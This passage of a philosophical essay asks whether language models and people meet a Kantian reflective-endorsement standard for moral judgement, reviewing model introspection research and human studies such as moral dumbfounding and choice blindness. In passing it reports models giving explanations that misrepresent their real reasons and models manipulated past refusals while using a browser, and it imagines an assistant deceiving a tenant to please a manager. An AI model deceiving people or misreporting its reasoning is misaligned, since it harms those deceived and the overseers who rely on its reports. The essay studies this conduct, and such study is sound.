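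Reflective endorsement may not need privileged access, however. Korsgaard doesn't think people's knowledge of their own minds is especially secure, and some philosophers hold that people learn about their own mental states much as they learn about other people's. Suppose the letting office's assistant rereads its draft, correctly concludes that it was written to please the manager, and recognises the draft as its own. The assistant has then represented its motive, even if a colleague could have identified that motive just as well. But this method finds only motives that leave traces in the text.

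### Reporting what drives a decision

*Self-Interpretability* (2025) examines something closer to motives. It trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between options using randomly generated weights for the options' attributes. For instance, a model choosing between flats might learn to give quiet three times as much weight as price. The experimenters then asked each model how much weight it gave each attribute.

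The reported weights correlated with the real ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. The original models, without this training, could not guess the weights (their correlations were 0.10 and −0.01), so the trained models were not simply listing what people usually want from a flat. Training on examples of accurate reports made the reports more accurate still.

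Singh and colleagues note that the reports may draw on knowledge stored in the network during training, instead of on monitoring the decision as the model makes it. Stored knowledge might be enough for reflection. A woman who knows from long experience that she gives in to flattery can guard against it without noticing it happen, as long as she recognises when it might be happening. But a correlation of about 0.5 still leaves a lot of room for error. A recently trained preference about flats may also be easier to report than a tendency to please that affects nearly everything a model writes.

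Models can also learn to predict what they will do. Singh and colleagues cite a study by Binder and colleagues (2024) in which a model trained for the task predicted its own behaviour better than another model given the same information. It may have done so by simulating its own response. This ability is useful, but a model could predict its behaviour without being able to identify the reasons for it.

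### Moral explanations

Models have learned from human writing what a good moral reason sounds like, which makes their moral explanations especially hard to take at face value. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 answers from 13 models to six well-known dilemmas, including whether a man called Heinz may steal a drug to save his wife. Another model classified each answer by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment (stage 1), through social expectations and rules (stages 3 and 4), to abstract principles (stages 5 and 6).

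The two highest stages accounted for 86% of the models' answers, compared with about 20% in people. About half of people reason at stage 4. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to answer as a moral philosopher, made no significant difference. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", by which they mean that training has taught the models the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally leads to it.

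The distribution of stages is weak evidence for this. A system that learned about morality from books would probably talk about principles from the start, whether or not it meant what it said, and there is no obvious reason why it should pass through a stage of fearing punishment first. Kasat and colleagues also find it suspicious that each model scored at nearly the same stage on every dilemma. They call the responses "logically indistinguishable", but two answers can share a stage and have little else in common. A Kantian, for example, would presumably score at stage 6 on dilemmas about both a broken promise and a runaway trolley.

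Their evidence of inconsistency is more worrying. Some models gave reasons at stage 5 or 6 for choices that fitted stage 3 or 4 better. The gap was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in two large models trained to reason. Across all the models, however, reasons and choices were fairly closely associated. Assigning a stage to a choice alone is also questionable, because Kohlberg classed people by the reasons they gave, and people at the same stage can disagree about what Heinz should do. Even a real mismatch would not show what produced the choice.

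To find out whether a model's explanation leaves out a reason that affected its answer, researchers have to change a possible cause and see what happens. They could have a letting office's AI assistant draft a message to a tenant twice from the same file, adding a note the second time that the manager gives more work to assistants that do as they are told. If only the second draft deceives the tenant, and the assistant's explanation mentions only office policy, the explanation has left out a reason that made a difference.

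Kasat and colleagues cite Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that models' step-by-step explanations can systematically misrepresent what caused their answers. They also cite Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, both trained to write out their reasoning, routinely produced reasoning that did not reflect how they had reached their answers. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) starts from this problem and investigates whether training could make explanations accurate. Its hypothesis is that a model can learn to describe its own internal workings better than another model can.

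Stated reasons can still be true. But if the assistant writes that it has examined its wish to please and set it aside, that sentence alone is poor evidence that it had such a wish or that the wish no longer influences the letter. People also sincerely give reasons that did not motivate them.

### Predicting a verdict and reasoning to one

Most research on the morality of language models does not examine what produced their verdicts. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar's *Beyond Verdicts* surveyed 69 papers that evaluated models' moral competence between 2020 and mid-2025. All but one tested verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference standard, such as the opinions of paid volunteers. About half collected justifications, and 27 assessed how good the reasoning was. None investigated whether the justifications were the real grounds for the verdicts.

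Kilov and colleagues use an analogy to explain why agreement with human verdicts is not enough. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as thinking that division always makes a number smaller, and it might not understand any mathematics. Similarly, a model could answer whether the false letter is wrong by estimating what most people would say. It would get the right answer because most people would say the letter is wrong, but if most people came to approve of deceiving tenants, the model would approve as well.

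Someone who reasons to the verdict considers the deception and the harm to the tenant, and would object even if everyone else in the office thought the letter was fine. On an easy case the two methods give the same answer, so a high score on easy cases does not show which one was used. A low score does not show this either, because a reformer who has thought hard about an accepted practice may disagree with nearly everyone. Researchers need cases where common opinion and good reasons support different verdicts, or where a change of wording should make no difference. Kilov and colleagues cite earlier research in which rewording a case without changing its moral content reversed models' verdicts.

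They also ran two experiments in which six models and a group of ordinary people listed the morally relevant features of each case, weighted them, gave reasons, drew a conclusion and said what other information would help. Nearly 600 other people then compared the answers in pairs. On 12 cases taken from published research, none of the models did significantly worse than the ordinary people on any of the five tasks. GPT-4o did best at identifying relevant features, and the results imply that judges would prefer its answer to the human one about 58% of the time.

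In their second experiment, Kilov and colleagues used 12 new cases that hid the important facts among irrelevant ones. Three models now did significantly worse than ordinary people at picking out what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, with an implied preference rate of about 41%. The models still gave reasons and drew conclusions about as well as ordinary people, and so did a group of professional philosophers.

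These models are now old, and style may have influenced the judges. The drop is still relevant because the letting office's assistant would face the second kind of case. But both experiments assessed only what the models wrote, so even an excellent score would not show that the reasons a model gave had led to its conclusion.

### Judging by a standard

Changing one feature of a case at a time can show what a model's verdicts depend on. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) does this with 302 difficult dilemmas and 22 models. In one dilemma, killing a gang's leader is the only way to save some hostages. One kind of variation spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and a third replaced strangers with the agent's family or friends. The researchers put each version to each model 60 times, varying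 the wording of the question and the order of the options.

In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models tended to follow the rule. Nearly all became more willing to break it in the altered versions, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that were stricter at first shifted about as much as the others. The 132 people surveyed on 20 of the dilemmas shifted by similar amounts, but they responded most to family ties, whereas most models responded most to the benefits.

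These shifts don't show that the models lacked a standard, since the benefits of an action are relevant on most moral views and many people think one owes more to one's children than to strangers. The effect of vivid descriptions is stronger evidence that they lacked one. If a model has already been told that the hostages are in danger, it is hard to see why their "terrified screams" should count as an extra reason, unless the screams show how badly they are suffering. A model that tested its inclinations against a principle should discount some of this effect.

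It isn't clear that written reasoning helps models to examine their first inclinations. Sauter and Schirmer ran their main experiment with the models' written reasoning switched off, and switching it on made only a marginal difference. The models may have used the reasoning to examine their first inclination and often kept it, or they may mostly have produced a justification for an answer they would have given anyway. The percentages fit both explanations. Haas and colleagues (2026), cited by Sauter and Schirmer, call for tests of how moral decisions respond to a range of moral and non-moral factors. Such tests would give a fuller picture of what a model's verdicts depend on, but they would not show whether the model had reflected, since a person's unreflective verdicts depend on such factors too.

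There is better evidence that models have moral concepts they could use to assess something. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked inside 14 models for representations of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They compared activations for violations of each with activations for other violations, including mere breaches of convention. The resulting patterns also separated Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. When Yu and colleagues artificially strengthened a pattern, the models' moral answers shifted in the expected direction.

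So the models' moral vocabulary corresponds to something inside them that influences their answers. This weakens the suggestion that they only string moral words together. But a model could have a concept of fairness without using it to assess its own conduct, just as the clerk may understand fairness very well and never apply it to his wish to please the manager.

### Questioning, rejecting and acting

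Another of Lindsey's experiments bears on whether a model can disown its output. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's side of a conversation where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model said the word had been an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test, but added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations from just before the word. This time the model accepted the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, not only on how strange the word looked.

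This is a little like checking whether one meant to do something, and it may be useful for reflection. But the model checked only whether it had intended the word, not whether it had any good reason to write it. A clerk asked about the false letter can truthfully say that he meant to send it, but the Kantian would still ask whether he had a good reason to. The check can also go wrong, since the model in the experiment accepted an intention that Lindsey had planted.

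Asking a model to criticise its own answer looks like a more direct test. The model may well change its answer, but this does not establish that it has rejected a motive. A model with a strong tendency to please might take the request as a sign that the user is unhappy and withdraw a good answer. Researchers would have to ask for criticism of both sound and unsound answers and see whether the model keeps the sound ones. They would also have to check its later conduct, since it could condemn flattery and still flatter the manager afterwards.

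Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that no such experiment could show that a model commits itself to anything. Following the philosopher Robert Brandom, he holds that people make commitments by having a place in a practice where others can challenge them, sanction them and stop taking their word. On this view, a reliable report about one's own states does not amount to a commitment, however much behavioural evidence supports it. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a place.

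His criterion suits responsibility better than judgement. Slave-owners seldom treated slaves as people whose objections they had to answer, yet slaves judged slavery to be wrong. Fenoglio could reply that slaves answered to one another, but a slave sold to a place where nobody spoke his language could still have judged what was happening to him.

Researchers can more easily study whether a model acts on its verdicts. Snoswell and colleagues say that models currently understand moral concepts far better than they can act on them. They cite, among other studies, Kumar and colleagues (2024), who found that models trained to refuse harmful requests were easy to manipulate into complying once they were operating a web browser. Kasat and colleagues found a close overall association between reasons and choices, which is evidence against such a gap, but those choices were only answers about imaginary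 cases. An assistant that says it would never deceive a tenant may still do so when handling a real tenant's case.

An experiment could address several of these questions at once. Researchers could train a model, as in *Self-Interpretability*, to give a known weight to the manager's approval when it chooses between drafts. They would then ask it to examine how it chooses, in some cases where the manager is right and others where he is wrong, and measure the weight again in its later choices. If the model named the motive, raised a relevant objection to it and then gave it less weight only where the objection applied, the model would come close to meeting all five conditions, though only for that one motive. A model that gave the motive less weight whenever anyone raised the subject would only have shown that it was easily influenced.

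### How the five conditions stand

The studies above used different models and tasks, and none tested a single motive against all five conditions. The verdicts below therefore apply to each condition separately. A model could meet all five conditions, each with a different state, without ever having endorsed or rejected anything.

| Condition | Verdict | Evidence still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Representing one's own motive | Partly shown | Accurate reports of a morally important motive, checked against the model's activations or choices |
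| Questioning it | Untested in these experiments | Signs that the model treats a motive it really has as one it need not act on |
| Assessing it by a standard | Partly shown | Cases in which the model applies a moral standard to its own motive, and not only to a scenario |
| Accepting or rejecting it | Partly shown for outputs, not for motives | A lasting change in the motive's influence that depends on the quality of the objection |
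| Acting on the verdict | Partly shown | A comparison of the model's verdicts with its conduct in realistic work |

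## The argument that ordinary people fail the same standard

A critic could take the gaps in the evidence on language models as grounds for denying that they make moral judgements. The parity argument answers that people have similar gaps. Set out in full, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If moral judgement requires reflective endorsement, a verdict is a moral judgement only if reflection produced it or governs it.
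2. Reflection neither produces nor governs many of the verdicts that people reach about right and wrong.
3. Those verdicts are moral judgements all the same.
4. So moral judgement does not require reflective endorsement.

Reflection produces a verdict if someone reaches the verdict by reflecting, like a clerk who spends an evening deciding whether he can send the false letter. It governs a verdict if the verdict comes first but has to survive a check. An experienced clerk might think "that's wrong" before he finishes reading the manager's instruction, then look over his reasons and keep the thought only if they hold up. To show that reflection did not produce a verdict, one can look for what did. It is harder to show that reflection does not govern a verdict, because one has to take away the person's reasons and see whether the person drops the verdict.

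The conclusion follows from the premises. A defender of the standard can reject the first premise by saying that moral judgement requires only the ability to reflect, even if the person doesn't use it on a given occasion. Or the defender can accept that people seldom reflect and conclude that they seldom make moral judgements.

### Denying that most people judge morally

The second reply isn't absurd, though it sounds desperate. People are often wrong about whether they meet a demanding description. Many say they understand how a zip works until someone asks them to explain it. A Kantian could argue that people likewise say "I judged that it was wrong" when they only disliked it.

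This leaves a great deal unexplained. When the tenant's friend says at once that it was wrong to send the letter, she is expressing more than a taste. She thinks the manager should have seen that it was wrong, and she would change her mind if she learned that the contract really did make the tenant forfeit the deposit. If that isn't a moral judgement, the Kantian needs to say what it is and why the rarer, reflective kind matters so much more, given that tenants get most of their protection from quick verdicts like hers.

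In "Only Androids Can Be Ethical" (2006), Joseph Emile Nadeau argued that an action is free only if the agent bases it on reasons it has fully thought out, and that only an agent that works strictly by logic can do this. Human brains don't work that way, so he concluded that people do not act freely and, if ethics requires freedom, are not ethical agents. But engineers could build androids around a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from premises by the rules of logic, and he held that these androids would be the first ethical agents on earth.

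Nadeau's argument should worry anyone who hopes to exclude machines by raising the standard, since a high enough standard might exclude everyone else. But his android might still fail the Kantian standard. A theorem prover's reasoning is complete only in the sense that it leaves no gap between premises and conclusion. If its first premise were that the letting office should make as much money as possible, it could derive the false letter without a mistake, and like Olson's program, it could not question the premise. An agent could produce the complete derivations Nadeau requires without having the distance from its own motives that Korsgaard requires, or have that distance without producing the derivations.

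In the same year, Sullins (2006) set a lower standard in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, arguing that a robot can be a real moral agent without being a person. Two of his three requirements are that the robot be significantly autonomous from its programmers and operators, and that its behaviour can't be explained without ascribing to it some predisposition or intention to do good or harm. Neither requirement mentions reflection, and most people meet both easily. They will not satisfy a Kantian, because independence from an operator is autonomy only in the engineer's sense.

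### Haidt's intuitionist model

Whether people reflect is an empirical question. Kohlberg, whose stages Kasat and colleagues applied to language models, thought that moral judgement came from conscious reasoning. *Our multi system moral psychology* (Cushman, Young and Greene, 2010) describes how later research challenged this view, largely because people could not give a rational basis for many of their strong moral convictions.

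The best-known challenge is Jonathan Haidt's *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail* (2001), which argues that quick intuitions cause moral judgements and that reasoning usually comes afterwards, if at all. An intuition in this sense is a judgement that appears suddenly and without effort, and the person is not aware of any steps that led to it. Reasoning is deliberate, takes effort and has at least some conscious steps. On this model, someone who has to justify a verdict reasons like a lawyer building a case rather than a judge looking for the truth, and the reasoning mainly serves to change other people's intuitions.

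If Haidt is right, reflection seldom produces moral judgements. However, he presents his model as a plausible alternative, not an established fact, and much of his evidence comes from outside morality. Some of the moral evidence comes from a 1993 study he published with Silvia Koller and Maria Dias. They asked people in Brazil and the United States about offensive but apparently harmless acts, such as a family eating its dead pet dog. People's answers about whether watching the act would bother them predicted their moral judgements better than their answers about whether it did harm.

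That finding is a correlation, and Haidt explains why correlations are weak evidence here. Earlier researchers had found that people who thought life begins at conception tended to oppose abortion, and had concluded that the belief led them to oppose it. Haidt points out that they may just as well have adopted the belief because they already opposed abortion. The same objection applies to his own result, since people may be bothered by eating a dog because they already think it wrong.

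The evidence that feelings drive moral verdicts has also weakened. *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review, cites an analysis of more than 50 studies that induced disgust to see whether it made moral judgements harsher. The effect was about a tenth of a standard deviation, and it disappeared after correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results. This counts against a simple theory that disgust produces moral judgements. It counts less against Haidt's main claim, because he holds that intuition is a kind of cognition and need not be an emotion.

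Haidt's model supports only part of the parity argument. He defines a moral judgement as an evaluation of someone's actions or character against virtues that a culture treats as obligatory. Quick verdicts count as moral judgements under this deliberately broad definition, but a Kantian has no reason to accept it. Haidt also says that he is describing how people judge, not how they ought to. A Kantian could therefore accept his whole model and reply that people are not judging as they should.

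### Knowing one's own motive

The first of the five conditions is representing one's own motive, and people are worse at it than they suppose. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 52 passers-by chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have made a difference when the experimenters asked about it directly.

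Nisbett and Wilson also discuss experiments closer to morality, in which Bibb Latané and John Darley studied people who witnessed an emergency. The more witnesses there were, the less likely each was to help. Participants insisted that the others had not influenced them, however the experimenters phrased the question. A man might stay in his seat because nobody else has got up, but believe he stayed because it was probably a false alarm. He could examine that reason carefully and never discover the real one.

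Nisbett and Wilson argue that people usually explain their behaviour by considering what would plausibly cause it. Outsiders who only hear a description of the situation tend to offer the same explanations as the people who were in it. So in these cases people seem to lack the privileged access that Song and colleagues require for a model's report to count as introspection.

These failures mostly concern influences that nobody would expect. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people often name the right cause when it is obvious, although they think an outsider would name it too. A clerk who is afraid of losing his job will probably know that this is why he is tempted to send the letter. That may be enough for reflective endorsement, as long as the obvious motive is the real one.

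### Questioning the first response

People would meet the second condition if they treated their first response as something they could keep or give up. The studies of verdicts seldom measure this directly, because someone who questions their first response and keeps it gives the same answer as someone who never questioned it. But researchers can test whether people change their answers when told to think.

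PsyPost's *reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes three experiments, with 165, 249 and 503 participants. The experimenters told some participants to think about their reasons and others to rely on their intuitions. In all three, the people who thought about their reasons responded more strongly to moral norms. They were more likely to oppose actions that caused harm and to support actions that prevented it.

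These results count against any version of Haidt's model on which private reasoning never influences moral verdicts, but they don't show how often it does so when nobody gives people instructions. If the instruction to think changed people's answers, they may not have been thinking much beforehand. But the comparison group was told to go by intuition, which may have stopped people who would normally have thought about their reasons.

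### Which standard people apply

Kohlberg's own data are relevant to the third condition, assessing the motive by a standard. He and his colleagues interviewed boys in the Chicago area about dilemmas such as the one in which Heinz steals a drug, then interviewed them again every three or four years for two decades. Anne Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues published the results for 58 of them in 1983. As adults, most reasoned at stage 3 (social expectations) or stage 4 (rules), and only roughly a tenth reached stage 5. None of the interviews gave clear evidence of stage 6, which comes closest to Kant, and the researchers dropped it from their scoring manual. Even on the higher figure that Kasat and colleagues give, most people do not argue from abstract principles.

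Kohlberg's data do not establish that most people fail to reflect. He scored how people defended their choices, which favours articulate people. More importantly, a man who says that Heinz should obey the law may have thought hard about why laws deserve obedience. He has a standard, though not Kant's. Stage 4 reasoning meets the third condition as long as he can also question that standard, so only someone who insists on a universal principle can use Kohlberg's data to show that most people fail.

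A better test is whether people know which principles their moral judgements follow. Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser tested this in a study published in 2006. They gave visitors to a website pairs of cases that differed in only one respect and asked those who judged one case to be worse to explain why. Some pairs contrasted harm through action with harm through inaction, such as pushing a swimmer under and choosing not to throw a rope. Others contrasted harm with and without physical contact, or harm as a means to an end with harm as a side effect.

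About 81% of the explanations were adequate for the difference between action and inaction, and about 60% were adequate for physical contact. Only 32% were adequate for the difference between means and side effects, although the participants' verdicts had followed that difference. *Moral judgment as information processing* treats inadequate explanations as dumbfounding and notes that a majority of participants gave them for only one of the three principles.

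People can often state a principle that fits their verdicts, which is evidence against the view that moral reasons are all improvised. It doesn't prove that the principle produced the verdict, since people can also notice a pattern in their own answers afterwards. Many participants could state the contact principle, that touching the victim makes a harm morally worse, but were reluctant to accept it. They had judged by a standard that they rejected on reflection, so they had not reached their verdicts by reflection, though they could still use it to criticise them.

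In a study published in 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order in which moral cases were presented affected professional philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's, even though philosophers study the principles involved. They tested more than 300 philosophers, along with larger groups of other academics and non-academics, and varied the order of familiar cases. For example, they asked about pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley either before or after asking about diverting the trolley with a switch. People who have just condemned the push tend to judge the switch more harshly. The order also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed at the end.

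Philosophers often revise their principles to fit their verdicts about cases, which is legitimate, but the order in which someone happens to read two cases is not a reason for accepting a principle. In a second study (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case before answering, but this did not reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they had held a stable opinion beforehand or were experts on the issue.

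This is some of the strongest evidence for the parity argument, because the participants had the training, motive and time to reflect. But the failure is partial. Order changes the proportion of people who give each answer, and many philosophers would presumably have given the same answer in either order. The philosophers may still have had a standard, but something irrelevant influenced how they applied it, as vivid descriptions may have done with Sauter and Schirmer's language models.

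### Keeping a verdict after losing the reasons

The fourth condition requires an agent to accept or reject something because of the assessment. If reflection governed people's verdicts, they would give up a verdict, or at least hold it less firmly, when all their reasons for it failed. Haidt and two colleagues tested this by interviewing people about a story in which adult siblings, Julie and Mark, have sex once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards.

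Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) named the resulting phenomenon in *Moral dumbfounding*, a report issued by the psychology department at Lund University. People are morally dumbfounded when they stubbornly keep to a moral judgement, with some puzzlement, despite having no reasons to support it. The interviewers questioned about 30 students at the University of Virginia and rebutted their reasons one by one. If a student mentioned birth defects, for instance, the interviewer could point out that Julie and Mark had used contraception. The share of students who said that what Julie and Mark did was all right rose from 20% at first to 32% by the end. Many of the others said something like "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong".

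Haidt and Björklund later reported that giving people an extra mental task during such interviews made them more dumbfounded, but did not change their verdicts or make them easier to persuade (quoted in the lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding*). If the verdicts had depended on the reasoning, one would expect interfering with the reasoning to affect them too.

The most thorough criticism comes from Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*. They suspected that the students still had reasons but had stopped mentioning them because the interviewer kept insisting that no harm was done. In their first study, 24 students rated, from 0 to 100, how believable it was that having sex would not damage the siblings' relationship. The average was about 25. The average was 20 for the claim that it would have no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them.

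In the second study, the researchers interviewed 28 students in roughly the original way. Twenty-one condemned the siblings, and none of them changed their mind. All 21 said they could not believe that the act would have no bad consequences, but 15 of them also chose the statement that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong, which on its own looks like dumbfounding. When the interviewer pointed out the conflict to the 17 whose answers were most inconsistent, they all admitted that they had been wrong to abandon their reasons. Most explained that they had felt under pressure or had thought they were supposed to assume no harm.

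Six students in the second study who began with remarks like "it's just wrong" also had reasons. When the interviewer asked them to say more, each explained the judgement with a rule. One said that this case was immoral because it was incest, and incest was inherently immoral. That rule gave him a reason for his judgement, though a Kantian might want to know why he accepted it.

In their third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who truly lacked reasons for their verdict. Of 53 students, 14 believed both that the act was harmless and that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of these 14 had still said the act was not all right. When interviewed, one explained that he had only been describing the usual norm, two changed one of their answers, and one kept his verdict but could not defend it. Royzman and colleagues conclude that the rate of dumbfounding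 is 1 in 53, which is not significantly different from zero.

That figure is a little misleading, because most of the 53 students either had no objection to the act or had a reason for their objection, so they could not have counted as dumbfounded under this definition. Only three condemned the act without a supporting reason. One of them was dumbfounded, but three people are far too few for an estimate. The study does show that people in this position are hard to find.

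People can also have a reason for a judgement without having made the judgement because of it. Royzman and colleagues acknowledge that some students may have believed the siblings would suffer because they already thought the act was wrong. If so, those students were defending a verdict they had already reached, like Haidt's lawyer, though they sincerely believed their reasons. They had reasons, so they were not dumbfounded, but reflection on those reasons had not produced their verdicts and may not have governed them either.

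Later replications fall between the two sides' positions. In the interviews for *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017), which used four stories, people admitted having no reason in 17% of responses and made unsupported declarations in 9%. In computer versions of the task, where people could admit having no reason by choosing an option on the screen, the rates were 20% in a college sample and 16% in an online one.

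McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, report that a follow-up to Royzman's work criticised its criteria for excluding people from the count. The follow-up estimated the rate of wrongful exclusions at 50%, compared with less than 10% under a stricter alternative, and still found some dumbfounding that neither harm nor norms could explain. McHugh and colleagues then ran the computer task outside Western countries. Half of 42 Chinese students and 49% of 181 Indian participants chose "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason" for at least one of four stories. The rate for any single story was 17% to 31% in the Chinese group and 11% to 26% in the Indian group. In a third sample of 253 people, mostly from the Middle East and North Africa, the rate for a single story was 9% to 19%.

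In India, the story about pushing a man in front of a trolley produced the most dumbfounding, which is strange because almost anyone can think of a reason against doing that. Perhaps people said they had no reason because the preceding screens had argued against every reason they could think of, or because those who claimed to have a reason then had to type it out. If people were avoiding the typing, we would expect them to say they had no reason more often in later stories, once they knew about the typing, but McHugh and colleagues found no significant effect of order in the Indian sample. In all the samples, participants said that, on average, their judgements were based more on reason than on gut feeling.

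Dumbfounding is therefore fairly common under a certain kind of questioning, but it is not the normal condition of moral judgement. Most people in most of these studies could give some sort of reason.

### Defending the opposite view

People can also lose track of what they have accepted. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* summarises the first experiment on choice blindness, in which participants chose the more attractive of two women's faces. The experimenters sometimes used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, and participants failed to notice 87% of these switches at the time. Some then explained their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had. This is confabulation, because those features cannot have led them to choose the other face. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness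 Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that researchers have replicated choice blindness in a variety of domains.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the trick with moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, such as whether an action that might harm the innocent can still be permissible. The rest rated statements about issues in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism. The statements on the first page were on a slip of paper that covered a second set. When the participant turned the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed the second set, in which some of the statements were reversed.

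The experimenter then asked participants to read out three of their answers and explain them. Two of the three had been reversed, so a woman who had strongly agreed that the government should not read people's e-mail now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should. To prevent misunderstandings, the experimenter summed up the apparent opinion and asked whether it was correct. Participants corrected slightly fewer than half of the reversals, counting those they claimed only afterwards to have noticed, and 69% of participants accepted at least one.

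Three raters who did not know the original answers read transcripts of what people then said, and all agreed that 53% of the participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. The accepted reversals moved people's ratings by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, so these were not only cases of indifference. People noticed reversals more often when they had stronger opinions on the statement, but they missed almost a third even when they had chosen 1 or 9. Those who said that they had strong moral convictions in general were no better at noticing reversals than anyone else.

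Participants might have noticed the trick and been too polite to say so, but Hall and colleagues made this less likely by taking no position themselves and by asking several times at the end whether participants had suspected anything. Participants could also easily say "I must have misread that", as many of those who did notice said. Those who hadn't noticed seemed surprised when they saw how the trick worked.

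If these people had accepted their original opinions after reflecting on them, one would expect more of them to notice a few minutes later that the opinions had been reversed. The study is therefore strong evidence that they failed the fourth condition. It also fits poorly with Haidt's model because, as Hall and colleagues point out, the reversed statements should have felt wrong if gut feelings had produced the verdicts. They suggest that argument may play a larger part in moral judgement than intuitionists allow. The participants did think of reasons for the position in front of them, but they did not ask whether it was their own.

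People may keep some trace of their original opinion even when they miss the switch. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) tested people in Argentina with political statements and found that they were less confident about switched answers, including those they had not noticed. This is a little like what happened with the language models that seemed to register an irregularity but could not say what it was. Unlike earlier work in Sweden, the Argentinian experiment did not change how people intended to vote, so accepting a reversed answer does not always affect later decisions.

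### Acting on the verdict

Hall and colleagues mention that what people say often fails to predict what they do, a problem that has long troubled psychologists. Ethics professors are a good test because they have usually thought about their verdicts. In a survey published in 2014, Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust asked American professors whether regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad. About 60% of ethicists said it was, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists and 45% of those outside philosophy said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, a difference that was not statistically significant.

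The figures suggest that a large difference in moral opinion can go with a small difference in conduct. They don't prove that any individual ethicist was inconsistent, since the ones who had eaten meat may all have seen nothing wrong with it. Acting against a verdict also doesn't always mean failing the fifth condition. An ethicist who occasionally eats a steak and feels bad about it may still meet the condition, though one who has stopped noticing the conflict probably doesn't.

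### Frequent failures and total ones

Two of the failures were complete, or nearly so. Nobody who chose the stockings on the right gave the stockings' position as a reason, and nobody in Kohlberg's Chicago sample clearly reasoned at stage 6. Neither result weakens the Kantian's case much, because ordinary reflection could hardly detect the effect of the stockings' position, and the five conditions, sensibly understood, do not require stage 6. The other failures are frequent but have many exceptions. Even in Hall's study, nearly a third of participants caught every reversal.

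The evidence therefore supports the claim that reflection often does not produce people's moral verdicts. It gives less support to the claim that reflection does not govern them, because the best evidence for this was dumbfounding, and much of that came from people who still had reasons. Nobody has checked a single verdict, from a person or a language model, against all five conditions, so the proportion of human verdicts that meet the whole standard is unknown.

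The parity argument does not depend on that proportion. One clear counterexample would refute the claim that every moral judgement requires reflection at the time, and the tenant's friend looks like one. The proportion still matters because it determines how much a defender of the claim gives up by denying that unreflective verdicts are moral judgements. The defender could dismiss rare cases as lapses, but unreflective verdicts appear to be common, so the defender would have to say that people are mistaken about a large part of their moral lives.

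A defender may point instead to how people responded when someone challenged their unreflective verdicts. Two of the four students in Royzman's final interviews gave up either a verdict or a principle once they saw that their answers conflicted. They hadn't examined these views together before, but they could when an interviewer gave them a reason to.

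## The reply that the standard concerns a capacity

A Kantian can answer the parity argument by rejecting its first premise. On this answer, people who make moral judgements must be able to reflect, and be answerable for not doing so, but they don't have to reflect every time. People who speak French keep that ability while they are silent. Similarly, the tenant's friend, who says at once that the letter was wrong, can still examine that verdict if asked. The experiments on stockings, siblings and switched opinions mostly recorded what people did on one occasion, not what they were able to do.

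### Kant's admission

Those experiments might not have surprised Kant. In the second section of the *Groundwork*, he writes that experience cannot show for certain whether anyone has ever done their duty purely because it was their duty. When he looks closely at human conduct, he finds self-interest everywhere, which he calls "the dear self". He says that even if a person examines himself as strictly as he can and finds no motive except duty that could explain some great sacrifice, a hidden impulse of self-love may have been the real cause, since people like to credit themselves with nobler motives than they have.

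Kant argues that reason requires certain actions whether or not anyone ever performs them. In his view, everyone ought to be an honest friend even if there has never been one, so he doesn't conclude that morality is too demanding.

This helps the Kantian less than it seems. An obligation can still hold when everyone fails to meet it, but if moral judgement required actual reflection and nobody reflected, there would be no moral judgements. Kant's admission does fit the idea that the requirement is addressed to beings who could meet it, since it makes little sense to tell someone to reflect if they can't.

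The admission also concerns why people act, not how well they judge. Kant thinks ordinary people can tell right from wrong about as well as any philosopher, and perhaps more reliably, because irrelevant considerations confuse philosophers. He could doubt that the clerk refused purely from duty and still be confident that the clerk knew the letter was wrong.

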